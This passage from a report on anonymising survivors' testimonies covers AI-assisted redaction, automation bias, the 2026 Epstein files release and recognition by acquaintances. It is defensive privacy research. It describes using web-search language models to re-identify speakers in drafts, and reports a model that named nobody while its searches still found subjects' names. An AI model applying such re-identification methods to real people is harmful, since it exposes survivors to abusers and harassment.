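The doctors did not restore the harmless words that the software had deleted by mistake. There were an average of 6.3 per note, or about 3,000 in all, including the name of a surgical device and a misspelling of "under". The team preferred to remove too much, which is reasonable for a dataset about eye medication, but a reviewer of testimonies would need to restore words as well as delete them.

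People and models also seem to make different mistakes. Adeseye and colleagues compared how well people and two local models classified identifiers in two interview studies. People misclassified only 1.5% and 0.9% of the direct identifiers, the lowest error rates of any method. But they misclassified 14% and 13% of the weaker contextual details, where Phi, a small Microsoft model, made the fewest mistakes. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a person and a model should catch more together than two people would.

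Some software is designed to divide the work between the program and the researcher. *U‑M Collaborators and Washington University Team Help Advance Safe Sharing*, an article from the US social science data archive ICPSR, describes De-ID, a program for interview transcripts that went on sale in early 2026. De-ID highlights high-risk details such as names in red, medium-risk ones such as dates and places in yellow, and low-risk ones such as ages in blue. It suggests a more general replacement for each, and the researcher who owns the data decides what to change.

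Albert Lai, one of the developers, says the software can't determine whether several details together identify someone, so the researcher must make the hardest judgement. The colours could also mislead reviewers. ICPSR's article puts driver's licence numbers in the blue group, although the US Safe Harbor rule lists licence numbers among the 18 identifiers that data holders must remove. This may be an error in the article, but a reviewer who trusted such a label would leave in a direct identifier.

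### Experiments with machine-marked text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In aviation and similar work, people follow a system's incorrect advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. In redaction, a reviewer might check the words a model has highlighted and skim the rest.

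In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface*, South, Mowery and colleagues (2014) tested whether reviewers benefit when software marks likely identifiers first. Seven reviewers looked for identifiers in sample medical documents. About half of the batches had already been marked by the software, and the reviewers could accept, correct or delete its marks and add their own.

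| Measure | Unmarked documents | Machine-marked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 82% | 80% |
| Precision | 91% | 81% |
| Agreement between reviewers (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Average time per mark | 13.7 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

*Results from South and colleagues, counting exact matches only. The scores also cover some terms that are not identifiers, such as diseases named after people.*

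The marks saved no time and made the reviewers' work slightly worse. But the software found only 20% of the identifiers in these documents, and most of its marks were wrong. It had found 92% in veterans' records, the kind of text its developers had trained it on. To reach a recall of 80%, the reviewers must have found at least three-quarters of the identifiers the software missed, so they clearly did not rely on its marks alone.

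This experiment therefore can't show what happens when the software is good enough to trust. South and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on marks that are usually right.

Better software saves time. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021), two people marked identifiers in 2,100 Australian pathology reports, using a different procedure for each third of the reports.

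| Procedure | Total time for 700 reports | Recall of the two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator checked the other's marks | 37.4 hours | 95.5% and 100% |
| Both worked separately, then settled their differences | 55.2 hours | 94.1% and 97.9% |
| Both started from software's marks | 27.8 hours | 94.4% and 99.3% |

*Results from Jonnagaddala and colleagues.*

The annotators worked fastest with the software's marks, but the team still recommends having one person check another's work because it judged the quality more reliable. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because the team measured recall against a final list that the same two annotators had agreed on. Anything both overlooked does not count as a miss. The annotator who scored 100% had checked the other's work and so had the most influence on the final list.

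People can also benefit from a model that is often wrong. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis asked people to decide whether government documents contained information too sensitive to release. Participants worked without help, with predictions from a simulated classifier that scored 0.7 for accuracy (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and with perfect predictions.

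Participants' accuracy rose by 37.9% with the imperfect predictions and by 60% with the perfect ones. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, a 60% rise means they scored at most about 0.63 without help. With the imperfect predictions, they probably did better than they or the classifier would have done alone. They also read faster, by 72.2% with the imperfect predictions and 61.6% with the perfect ones. These gains are encouraging, but participants were judging whole documents and did not have to find every sensitive phrase.

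Research on a related medical task found a similar result. In a randomised trial reported in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 17 research staff searched clinical notes for side effects. With AI assistance, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and accuracy improved.

Reviewers may respond differently to the same help. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people evaluating AI suggestions, found that attitudes to AI predicted success better than demographic factors did. A charity would probably learn more from testing its reviewers on sample texts than from looking at their backgrounds.

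The evidence is less encouraging for contextual details. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether people and software notice details that reveal something only in combination. In one example, a guest asks a host for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and a list of carbohydrates in the meals, which together suggest diabetes.

The benchmark contains 5,000 artificial messages, written mostly by language models. In its human study, reviewers working alone rarely spotted such groups of clues. Reviewers helped by a detector did not make up for what it missed, so the help was only as useful as the detector. The messages deliberately hide their clues and reveal attributes such as health or occupation rather than a name, so the test may be harder than reviewing ordinary testimony. Still, it tests the kind of judgement that gates usually leave to people.

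### Models that check people's work

The Finnish Social Science Data Archive reversed the usual order by using AI to look for what people had missed. Staff took two interview transcripts that researchers had already anonymised, added names, places, organisations and job titles, and recorded each addition. They asked several versions of Microsoft's Copilot to find the added details.

The ordinary chat tool missed common first names such as Hannu, and a tool designed for data tables missed identifiers in every category. A slower agent that can search the web found all the names and places, including two place names that staff had added to the text but forgotten to put on their own list. It took over an hour to mark identifiers directly in a transcript. A custom agent that only listed the identifiers did almost as well in under a minute. Both agents missed the Finnish word for "head chef".

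The slower agent was less reliable when staff asked it to do the anonymising itself. It kept a person's work history because each job was common, although the sequence of jobs might identify someone. Staff thought a researcher would probably have made the history more general. In this case the model was better than people at finding names but worse at judging what the remaining details revealed together.

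The archive suggests that staff could check the model's list of identifiers instead of reading a 40-page transcript. That saves a lot of time, but the list can contain only what the model detected. For Ilse's account, it might include the police station and the cannery but omit the biscuit tin and the boots. The archive advises looking up the listed items in the transcript, but that doesn't help staff find identifiers the model missed.

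The lists also varied between runs, and the custom agent sometimes got stuck repeating one word. The trial was small, with two test transcripts and one interview from a real deposit. Its published account was written with help from the Copilot agent, which had done very well in the trial.

A charity could measure automation bias in its own staff by planting identifiers in narratives and comparing how many staff catch with and without a model's marks.

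### A joint review that removed only names

*AgentDoxx* unintentionally tested joint review while preparing its artificial interviews. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini separately compared each interview with a list of facts about the person it was based on. They flagged direct identifiers, factual errors and anything that did not fit the person's occupation. People then reviewed every interview that either model had flagged.

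The reviewers removed the names of all people. For other names, they considered how the speaker was connected to them. They removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker only worked there. They also removed the title of a book or film if the speaker had created it. This took more judgement than masking every capitalised word, but the best attackers still named nearly half the subjects.

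This does not mean that the reviewers did their job badly, because the review was designed to target direct identifiers and leave contextual details in. The researchers needed interviews whose subjects an attacker might be able to identify. They had also told the model that wrote the interviews to hint at direct identifiers instead of stating them. About 31% of the facts on the source lists appeared explicitly in the interviews, and another 22% appeared indirectly.

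The result shows how little protection a careful joint review can give when its instructions cover only names and similar identifiers. A charity with the same instructions would leave in the mention of Ilse's flood even if every reviewer followed them perfectly. The result can't show how well people and models would do if they tried to remove identifying combinations.

### Hiding missed names among invented ones

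Replacing names with realistic invented ones can also conceal the real names that software and people miss, which developers call "hiding in plain sight". If the software used blanks instead, one missed name, such as "Ilse", would stand out.

Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"*, asked four people to find the real identifiers in 200 medical documents de-identified with this method. On average they found 26.8% of them, and 37.2% of their guesses were correct. Readers from the institutions where the documents originated found 32%, compared with 22% for outsiders, so local knowledge probably helped. The readers found only 23% of patients' names, but 57% of their guesses about those names were correct.

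Software makes the attack stronger. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who builds an imitation of the data holder's software. If the imitation misses a name, the original probably missed it too. They say a machine learning attack could expose about two-thirds of the missed identifiers. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) notes that poor invented names can also help an attacker tell them from real ones.

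Most systems use the same invented name for a person throughout a document. Osborne and colleagues point out that this can expose a name the software misses. If Ilse's name appeared five times and the software changed four of them to "Anna", the fifth would stand out. Their alternative chooses a new invented name about half the time, so the five might read Anna, Anna, Marta, Ilse, Rosa.

In simulations on hospital records, this reduced the share of documents with an exposed identifier from 27.1% to 0.1% when the software missed one identifier in 1,000. When the software missed far more, 57.7% of documents were still exposed. The researchers calculated exposure by comparing how often real and invented values occurred, and did not ask anyone to look for the real ones.

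Changing names might be tolerable in records that only a computer will analyse, but it would make a testimony very hard to follow. A reader of Ilse's account might think she had several daughters. The method also does not hide unusual events. Osborne and colleagues say their software cannot replace descriptions such as "governor's wife" or the details of a strange accident, so it would presumably leave in the mention of the boots too.

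Invented names also make the human check harder, because the reviewer, like the attacker, has trouble telling which names are real. The reviewer should therefore check the text before the software inserts the invented names, or compare it with a list of them.

### A gate that attacks its own draft

A stronger check would test whether the speaker can still be identified from the finished text. In the invented example below, a charity has used local software to mask the most obvious details in Ilse's account.

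> I was in my late teens when I came to [town] to gut herring at the cannery. The foreman kept my passport in a biscuit tin. In [month, year], the week of the flood, I walked out in his wife's boots, nine miles to the police station, and not a soul stopped, not a one. I cut hair now, and my daughter is ten.

A model with web search then tries to identify the speaker. It lists its candidates, the pages it found and the wording that led it to them. Suppose it finds a news story about the flood, which leads it to Harnsey, and then a report of the foreman's trial that mentions the biscuit tin. Instead of Ilse, it names a woman whom the newspaper quoted about the case.

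An automatic test that counted only correct names would pass this draft, but a person who knows who Ilse is can see that it should fail. The model identified the right town and trial, so a more persistent attacker might find Ilse. Its answer also implies that another woman's employer held her captive, or at least attaches someone else's story to her name.

The reviewer removes the flood and the biscuit tin and makes the workplace vaguer. She keeps the passport, because it is central to what happened. She also removes Ilse's present job and her daughter's age, which the model did not use but the foreman could use to find Ilse.

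> I was in my late teens when I came to work in a food factory. The foreman kept my passport. One day I walked out in borrowed boots, miles to the police station, and not a soul stopped, not a one.

In a second attack, the model gives no name but lists three trials that fit, including the right one. Only one of the trial reports mentions a walk to a police station, so the reviewer changes "miles to the police station" to "miles to get help". In a third attack, the model finds neither a candidate nor a trial. A second model, which was not used in the editing, also finds nothing.

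The model searches more pages than a reviewer has time to read and finds connections she may not know about. The reviewer judges whether a near miss is dangerous, whether an edited passage is still true and whether the account still conveys what Ilse wanted to say. Ideally she reads the draft and marks her own concerns before she sees the model's report, so that a clean report doesn't make her careless.

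Parts of this procedure have some experimental support. In *AgentDoxx*, redacting passages that resembled those used in earlier attacks protected people considerably better than entity masking. Training also made the small model more selective: a larger model had also marked 77% of the text it marked, up from 20% before training, so a reviewer would have fewer false alarms to read through. But Wen and Li edited the interviews automatically, so their results can't show how much a person's judgement would add.

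### What a pass proves

A pass shows that particular models, with particular search tools, failed to identify the speaker in a certain number of attempts on a certain day. That is useful evidence, especially if the same models could identify her from an earlier draft, but its strength depends on which models and tools were used. In the *AgentDoxx* defence tests, Kimi K3 identified nearly everyone from the untreated interviews, but GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified only 42%. A charity that tested with the weaker model would have passed more than half of those interviews unedited.

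A single attempt also proves little, because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose each attempt independently has a 20% chance of naming the speaker. Three attempts would all fail about half the time, and the charity would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

If a model refuses to name the subject, a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the text is anonymous. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but its searches still retrieved the subject's name for 62% of the interviews. The reviewer therefore needs to read the search record as well as the answer. She should also check that the attacking model will name people at all, perhaps by testing it on a text about a colleague who has agreed to take part.

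Editing a text against one model can protect it from that model alone, so the final test should use a different one. Even then, passing doesn't rule out identification by later models, with later sources, or by a human intruder with access to private records. It also gives almost no assurance about the foreman, who would still recognise her story.

### Who receives the raw testimony

If the charity sends Ilse's original account to an outside company's model, it discloses her story before the model removes anything. A contract may limit how long the company keeps the text, who can read it and whether the company can train models on it, but the company has still received it.

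The Finnish Social Science Data Archive's university legal team allowed it to test Copilot on transcripts that researchers had already anonymised. As of autumn 2025, the archive could not use AI applications to anonymise the original interviews, which nearly always contain a lot of personal data.

A holder can reduce the disclosure by replacing names before the text leaves its computer. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes software that does this for questions to a language model, then puts the real names back into the answer. In a test on 1,124 artificial questions, it restored every name that it should have. But it recognises only explicit identifiers, such as names and structured numbers. The company would receive Ilse's account under an invented name but with the flood, the tin and the boots intact, and those details might be enough to identify her.

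Running the model locally keeps the raw text away from the provider. The UK Data Service makes the data holder responsible for checking that the software is set up this way, since a program installed on a laptop may still upload text. The charity also has to protect the laptop and decide which staff can open the files. Local processing does not make it any harder to identify people from the published version.

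It may also mean using a weaker model. In *QuasiLeak-Bench*, local models did far worse than the large commercial ones, mainly because they missed most of the revealing groups of clues altogether. But after training on the benchmark's own examples, a model with only 4 billion parameters did better on new messages than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model that had received only instructions. That is promising for small organisations, although somebody would first have to produce suitable training examples, and a charity should not share real testimonies for that purpose.

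Attacking a draft with web search is harder to keep local because, even if the model runs on the charity's own computer, its search terms can disclose the details the reviewer is about to remove. The charity can limit this by first removing obvious clues, then attacking the draft with a local model that has no web access, and searching the web only when those steps leave nothing more to remove.

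## What happened when institutions released survivors' records

In January 2026 the US Department of Justice published millions of pages about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who sexually abused girls and young women for years and died in jail in 2019. More than 500 people had reviewed the files, mainly to protect his victims, but the published pages still contained many victims' names. This is the best-documented large release of survivors' records, because the department published its instructions to reviewers and the victims' lawyers knew which names to look for.

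### How the department reviewed the files

The Epstein Files Transparency Act became law on 19 November 2025. It gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish nearly all its records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell, but allowed it to withhold information that would identify victims. The department missed the deadline. On 5 January, prosecutors told a court that more than 2 million documents were still under review (Hill, 2026, *Epstein files*). The largest release followed on 30 January and brought the total to nearly 3.5 million pages.

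Under the Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), each reviewer first decided whether a document fell under the Act, then marked the passages to black out. The review software highlighted names from a confidential list of victims. The department warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and did not work in spreadsheets or images, so reviewers had to check every document in full.

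Besides victims' names, reviewers also had to remove birthplaces, home addresses, employers, medical details and the names of relatives and associates. They had to consider whether anything else could identify a victim, such as when and where she went to school or held a particular job. Under these rules, reviewers would have removed the reference to Ilse's cannery and probably the names of the women who worked beside her.

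At Maxwell's trial, some witnesses had testified under false first names to hide victims' identities. The names were too common to put on the list, so reviewers had to work out from context whether a first name in an email referred to one of these witnesses. If they left such a name in, a reader could connect the email with public testimony.

The department described several layers of checking in a letter to Congress, the Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026).

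| Check | Who did it | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| First review | More than 500 lawyers and other staff | The collected files |
| Second review | 40 specialised lawyers | A sample of the first reviewers' work |
| New York check | Federal prosecutors | Court-restricted records: every document in which a search found a known victim's name, especially sensitive documents, and a random sample of the rest |
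| Florida check | 36 lawyers, then 10 others | Files from the Florida cases, followed by searches for sensitive information about victims |

*Checks on the Epstein files, as the department described them.*

Checking a sample can show what kinds of mistakes reviewers make and how often, but it finds only the mistakes in the sample. If the 40 lawyers had reread 5% of the pages, they would have seen only about 5% of the missed names. They reported common errors to the first reviewers, who could then look for similar ones elsewhere. Searching for every listed name is much better at finding correctly spelled names, but the letter describes such searches only for the New York and Florida checks.

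The department collected more than 6 million pages, or about 12,000 for each of 500 reviewers. At one minute a page, each reviewer would need 200 hours to read their share, though they could skip duplicates once they recognised them. By comparison, the law students who annotated human rights judgments took 22 minutes for about 1,400 words.

In the House Oversight Committee's *Final Bondi Transcript* (2026), Pam Bondi, the attorney general at the time, said that lawyers worked over Christmas and New Year, some until one or two in the morning, and that many also had other duties. The list of victims kept growing, so reviewers had to search again for each new name. The department removed other names from the list after deciding that they no longer needed protection, and it warned Congress that the redactions were probably inconsistent.

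### How many people it exposed

Brad Edwards and Brittany Henderson, lawyers who represent victims, had given the department a list of 350 names on 4 December. Two days after the main release, the Wall Street Journal searched for 47 victims' full names and found 43. More than two dozen belonged to people who had been minors when Epstein abused them. Several women's names appeared more than 100 times, according to the Journal's article as republished by To Vima, and some files gave home addresses.

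The Journal's 47 names may not be typical, so the 91% it found can't be applied to everyone on the list. But if all 43 people were on the lawyers' list, the release exposed at least 12% of those listed. Edwards and Henderson told two federal judges they had reported thousands of errors on behalf of nearly 100 survivors within 48 hours, according to CNN's *Epstein victims’ lawyers ask judges to force takedown of released Epstein files*. The release exposed more than 100 people, according to a later lawsuit.

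Some of the errors are hard to explain as lapses of attention. The lawyers said that reviewers had removed one name from an email listing 32 underage victims and left the other 31, and that in another email they had removed ten names but left one in the middle of the list. The second error looks like an oversight, but the first suggests that the reviewer, or the software, recognised only one person on the list as a victim. The release also included a picture of a survivor's driving licence, and highlighting did not work on images of that kind.

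The lawyers argued that the department could have caught most of this by typing each victim's name into its own search page before publication. That would have missed misspellings and names in pictures, but it would probably have found at least the names of more than two dozen people abused as minors, which still came up in the department's keyword search two days after the release.

### What an error rate of 0.1% means

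Officials gave very different figures for the share of the release that contained errors.

| Figure | Source | Pages, if it applies to 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general who supervised the review, two days after the release | 35 |
| 0.1% | A department spokesperson, a few days after the release | 3,500 |
| About 1% | Bondi in May, recalling what Blanche had said | 35,000 |

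*Official estimates of the error rate, from reports by To Vima and CNN and the committee's transcript.*

The lowest figure is hard to reconcile with thousands of reported errors. Blanche may have meant a proportion of 0.001, or 0.1%. Bondi did not explain what her 1% was a percentage of. The 0.1% covered only pages on which someone had already found identifying information, so the true rate was probably higher.

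Even an accurate rate per page would be a poor measure of the risk to each person. Most pages in a collection like this probably name no victim, and every such page lowers the rate. If the department had released another 3.5 million of them, the rate would have fallen to 0.05% without protecting anyone. One unredacted page for each of the 350 people on the lawyers' list would have exposed them all, yet those pages would make up only 0.01% of the release.

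The risk also depends on how many pages name the same person. Suppose 5% of the 3.5 million pages, or 175,000, named a victim. If reviewers made errors on 3,500 of those pages, their error rate on pages naming victims would be 2%. A woman named on one page would then have a 2% chance of exposure, while a woman named on 100 pages would have an 87% chance by the formula for missed identifiers. The people most at risk would be those who featured most in the investigations, including survivors who had given long statements to the police.

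That calculation assumes the errors were independent, which they probably were not. If a name was missing from the highlighted list, reviewers may have overlooked it on nearly every page. Such errors expose fewer people, but each of them many times, as happened to the women whose names appeared more than 100 times.

Duplicates make the problem worse. Investigators in Florida and New York had shared files for years, so the same document could reach several reviewers. If each of five copies had a 95% chance of being redacted correctly, there would be only a 77% chance that all five were. A reader can use a single badly redacted copy to fill in the blanks in the others.

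### Taking the names down again

Edwards and Henderson told the department about the problem within an hour of the main release. The department took down the documents that people reported and republished them with more redactions. But victims or their lawyers first had to find the errors, and some had to submit more than 100 links. The name of a victim who had been a minor appeared 20 times in one document, according to the lawyers, and the department at first corrected only three of these. By Monday 2 February, the department said it had removed everything reported by the previous evening and was running its own searches.

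The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) was still finding problems six months later. Its reporters compared an early copy of the release with more than 800,000 files they had collected from the department's website by mid-February. According to DW's *Epstein files* (2026), the department had removed more than 500,000 files in between. DW does not say how many of these named victims, so the figure isn't a count of redaction errors.

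By late July, DW had found dozens of files that could still identify survivors, witnesses or informants. In one transcript, reviewers had removed a survivor's name throughout, except at the end, where a lawyer thanked her by name. The department did not respond to DW's findings.

Audio recordings had similar problems. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology analysed more than 150 with DW and found that the redactions varied in style and quality. In one recording of a call to a tip line, a beep covered the caller's phone number but not their name. Another copy of the call in the release included both. DW concluded that witnesses and informants had apparently not received the protection meant for victims, although the department's instructions told reviewers to remove the names of confidential sources and cooperating witnesses.

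Correcting a released file doesn't change the copies people have already saved, and it can draw attention to what the department wanted to hide. DW could tell which files had changed since the first release, and so could anyone else with an early copy.

### What happened to the survivors

Within two days, media outlets and people with large social media followings were publishing women's names, according to the Journal. Several survivors described media harassment and death threats in statements for the lawyers' letter to the judges. One said the release put her and her child at physical risk.

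Reuters' *Epstein abused them. The Justice Department exposed them. Now they’re under attack* (2026) identified 23 of Epstein's accusers who had faced threats, harassment or intimidation. The release did not cause all of this, since some accusers had already spoken publicly. One woman received threats after a news conference in September 2025, months before the main release. The harassment intensified after her name appeared at least 46 times in the files, and classmates taunted her 12-year-old daughter about Epstein. The records of survivors who have spoken publicly therefore need just as much care, because further exposure can still increase the danger to them and their families.

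Some women suffered because readers misunderstood their emails. Epstein had employed several of his victims as assistants, and their emails to him expressed gratitude or affection that they say he demanded. People who did not know that these women were victims circulated the emails on social media. Removing the women's names would have protected them from this, but adding an explanation would probably not have helped once people shared the emails without it.

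### The lawsuits and the audit

In March 2026 a woman known in court as Jane Doe 1 sued the US government and Google on behalf of herself and other victims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* (2026), she alleges that the Justice Department prioritised releasing many files quickly over protecting survivors' privacy, knowing that this would expose people. She also alleges that Google kept displaying victims' details after her lawyers asked it to remove references to her.

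Part of the lawsuit concerns AI Mode, a Google feature that answers searches using what it finds online. The lawsuit alleges that a search for a survivor's name can produce her contact details, her city and her connection with Epstein. The search agents in earlier studies started with a story and looked for a name, but here someone who already knows the name, such as an employer or a new neighbour, could learn about the abuse without looking for it.

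xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, is now a defendant too. The government and both companies have asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the disclosure was not wilful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*. Wilfulness matters because the Privacy Act, the US law at issue in the claim against the government, allows damages only for intentional or wilful violations. The department can therefore admit that it made mistakes and still contest the case.

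In July, several members of Congress introduced a bill that would let survivors and US states sue the department for violating the original Act.

The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, announced an audit in April. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Compliance with the Epstein Files Transparency* covers how the department collected the records, redacted them, and dealt with concerns after publication. The audit was still under way in July 2026, and the inspector general has promised a public report. That report could help other data holders by explaining, for example, how large the second reviewers' sample was and why a list of known names failed to protect so many people.

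### Whether AI did any of the redacting

The department did not mention AI in the reviewers' instructions or in its letter to Congress, where it referred to "manual review". More information came from a lawsuit brought in April by Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who argues that the department improperly withheld and redacted records. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) gives the history of the case.

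In November the department filed a declaration identifying its review software as Everlaw, a platform for examining large collections of legal documents. Phang (2026) described this as an admission that the department had used "AI software to redact & withhold documents". Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), although sympathetic to her case, reports that it was unclear whether reviewers had used them.

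The filing also included instructions for redacting documents in batches. This does not necessarily involve AI, since ordinary software can black out a word wherever it appears.

A week later, the trial lawyer Michael Popok argued on a podcast that the department had probably used Everlaw's AI translation on the foreign-language files. He inferred this because the platform has such a feature, according to Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026). Even if he is right, translating a document is different from redacting it. Popok also complained that the official record the government filed was only a page and a half long and did not list nine training videos, which might have shown how reviewers used the software.

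*DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions* (Keough, 2025), published before the main release, gives a different account, citing unnamed federal prosecutors. They said that the department had searched nearly all the files with AI tools from the company Veritone and a program of its own, that the tools often failed on large collections, and that dozens of lawyers were checking AI redactions for errors. No other source confirms this account. It could be compatible with the declaration, because the department might have used one system to search the files and another to review them.

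The known contents of the declaration show which platform the department used, but not whether AI suggested or made any redactions. The release therefore does not prove that AI redaction fails, or that people fail without AI. Software did help reviewers by highlighting names, and they may have paid less attention to text it had not highlighted, but nobody has measured this.

The department does plan to use such tools more widely. Keough quotes its plan for Veritone, under which the amount of human oversight depends on the task. For example, staff who transcribe phone calls in bulk to search them for relevant calls by keyword would need to correct little or nothing. That is reasonable for finding calls, since one wrong word rarely matters. Using the same transcripts for redaction would be dangerous, because a search for a victim's name would miss every place where the software had transcribed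 it wrongly. Speech recognition got many words wrong in the tests on phone calls.

The files in foreign languages will be another test. The department set them aside because its first reviewers could not tell whether they fell under the Act. In June a judge ordered it to begin reviewing and producing them, and in October an appeals court refused to pause the review, though that ruling does not require the release of any particular record. If the department relies on translation software, reviewers could miss names that have been altered or spelled in several ways. The anonymising tool Presidio also protected people much less well in Spanish and Chinese than in English.

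### What the case can show about other releases

Few charities will have to review 6 million pages under a deadline set by Congress. A small team with 30 interviews and several months could read each one many times, and would probably do much better at removing names. The case also became well known because it went wrong, so it can't show how often large releases fail.

Most of the documented failures were also of the simplest kind, in which a name, address or phone number stayed in the text. The release is therefore evidence of how well an organisation can carry out its own rules under pressure, but much weaker evidence of whether a correctly redacted statement still identifies someone. In the Anthropic interviews, by contrast, the researchers identified people from what they said about their work.

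Contextual failures in the Epstein files would be much harder to count. A lawyer can search for 350 names, but not for a remark that only a former classmate would recognise. Some survivors may be identifiable from pages that comply with the department's rules, and the exposed names make this more likely. If one document names a woman and describes how she met Epstein, a reader may recognise the same meeting in a statement from which reviewers removed her name.

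Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which finished in 2017, turned many of its private sessions with survivors into short written narratives, changed the names and published them. The Truth Project, part of the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse in England and Wales, published summaries of what survivors had told it, with names and identifying details changed.

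Writing a new summary should be safer than redacting the original record. A reviewer redacting Ilse's account could overlook the flood, whereas a writer summarising it would have to choose to include it. A short summary also contains less of the speaker's own language and fewer details that could be combined to identify her. However, readers get the inquiry's version of her story, without much of her wording.

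Even with the names changed, a summary may match testimony the survivor gave at a public hearing. A lack of reported identifications would be weak evidence that such narratives are safe. The Epstein survivors discovered their exposure because their names were searchable, but a survivor whose brother recognises her in an inquiry's summary and doesn't tell her may never find out.

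## What survivors ask for, and recognition by people who know them

Even if an inquiry changes every name in a survivor's story, her brother may still recognise it. Most tests of anonymised texts can't measure this risk, because the "intruders" who try to identify the speaker know nothing about that person beforehand. Evidence of the risk comes mainly from interviews with survivors and families, and from researchers' accounts of what happened after they published.

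### How an acquaintance recognises a story

Unlike a stranger, the foreman only has to decide whether a story he is reading is Ilse's, and he can compare it with what he remembers. He could do this even with the version of her account that the charity's test attackers failed to trace:

> I was in my late teens when I came to work in a food factory. The foreman kept my passport. One day I walked out in borrowed boots, miles to get help, and not a soul stopped, not a one.

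Suppose the charity publishes 200 accounts of forced labour, and 1 in 1,000 accounts would mention both a confiscated passport and an escape in borrowed boots. On average, 0.2 of the other accounts would match Ilse's by coincidence. If the foreman knows that her account is in the collection, there is about an 83% chance that a matching account is hers. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that she spoke to the charity, that chance falls to 33%. But if the reviewer had left in the biscuit tin, and only 1 in 100 of the coincidental matches mentioned one, the foreman could be 98% sure even if he started from the same 10% estimate. A charity can therefore make recognition less certain by keeping secret who took part, but a few unusual details can remove most of that protection.

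Because the foreman already knows Ilse's name, much of the harm comes from his learning that she talked and what she said about him. An editor can't easily keep him from recognising the events, since the testimony is about them.

Campbell's team had perpetrators in mind when it edited its 32 interviews with survivors of sexual assault. According to APS Observer, the team told participants that it would remove names, dates, places and details about the assault and the trial by default. The team also describes blurring or cutting histories of trauma and help-seeking, and details of interactions between two people. Such deep cuts can work in a study of how survivors seek help afterwards, but a charity that wants to show what happened inside a cannery could not cut as much.

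Like the foreman, other participants may recognise who gave an account. *Internal Confidentiality* (Tolich, 2004) distinguishes two promises that researchers tend to treat as one. External confidentiality protects participants from being identified by people outside the research, while internal confidentiality protects them from having what they said in a private interview recognised by each other. If the charity interviewed five women from the cannery, each could probably work out who gave each of the other accounts, and might learn what a friend really thought of her.

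Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2015), in *Anonymising interview data*, describe this problem in interviews with more than 50 people who had a relative in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. The participants lived all over the UK, but some had met in the few specialist rehabilitation units or in support groups. The team also interviewed several members of the same family, some of whom did not want the others to recognise parts of what they said. Doctors and lawyers in the field were the intended readers and might also recognise participants, since a doctor could identify a family from a single word that the patient had called out.

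Some participants had said things they had told nobody else. One woman described how controlling her husband had been before his injury and said she had "found liberation" through it. She suggested using a different pseudonym for that passage, and the researchers did. Splitting one person's words between several pseudonyms stops a reader who recognises one passage from attributing the rest to the same speaker. But it can mislead readers about how many people said what, and Saunders and colleagues accept that this compromises the data.

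No known experiment directly measures recognition by acquaintances. The Textwash readers, the German law students and the search agents in *AgentDoxx* had no personal knowledge of their subjects. The tests on UK census tables and on medical documents with invented names suggest that inside knowledge helps with identification. A direct test could use volunteers instead of survivors. Each volunteer would describe a difficult period at work, and a colleague who had been there would try to pick out that account from 20 anonymised ones. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

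### Disguises that failed

In *Saints, Scholars and Schizophrenics*, a study of mental illness in rural Ireland, the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes gave the village where she had lived the pseudonym "Ballybran". American academics treated the book as a classic, while the Irish press attacked it as a violation of the community's privacy. In *Ire in Ireland*, Scheper-Hughes (2000) recounts that she returned in the summer of 1999, about 20 years after publication, and was expelled from the village. *Beyond Pseudonyms* (2024) calls the village "imperfectly pseudonymized".

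A better pseudonym would not have hidden the community's identity from the villagers, who knew which anthropologist had stayed in their homes. The invented name could protect them only from readers elsewhere. The case shows that people can still resent an author for a disguise two decades later, but not how many individuals were recognised by their neighbours. Some of the anger was also about how the book portrayed the community as a whole.

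While searching for information about coma, a participant in the brain injury study came across an article that quoted the interviews and worked out which pseudonym was his. He cheerfully emailed the researchers about it and linked the article to his Facebook page. His friends could then have looked for him in the article, and anyone who identified him might have been more likely to recognise other members of his family.

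People can recognise their own words more easily than others can, so his case is weak evidence of how often others would have identified him. But the researchers learned of it only because he wrote to them. *The Management of Confidentiality and Anonymity in Social Research* also records accidental disclosures, as well as researchers' habits of omitting data or changing people's key characteristics to protect them. Researchers can report only the disclosures they hear about, and they may not hear when a relative or perpetrator recognises a survivor, because the relative has no reason to tell them and the perpetrator has good reason to keep quiet.

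### What survivors said about archiving

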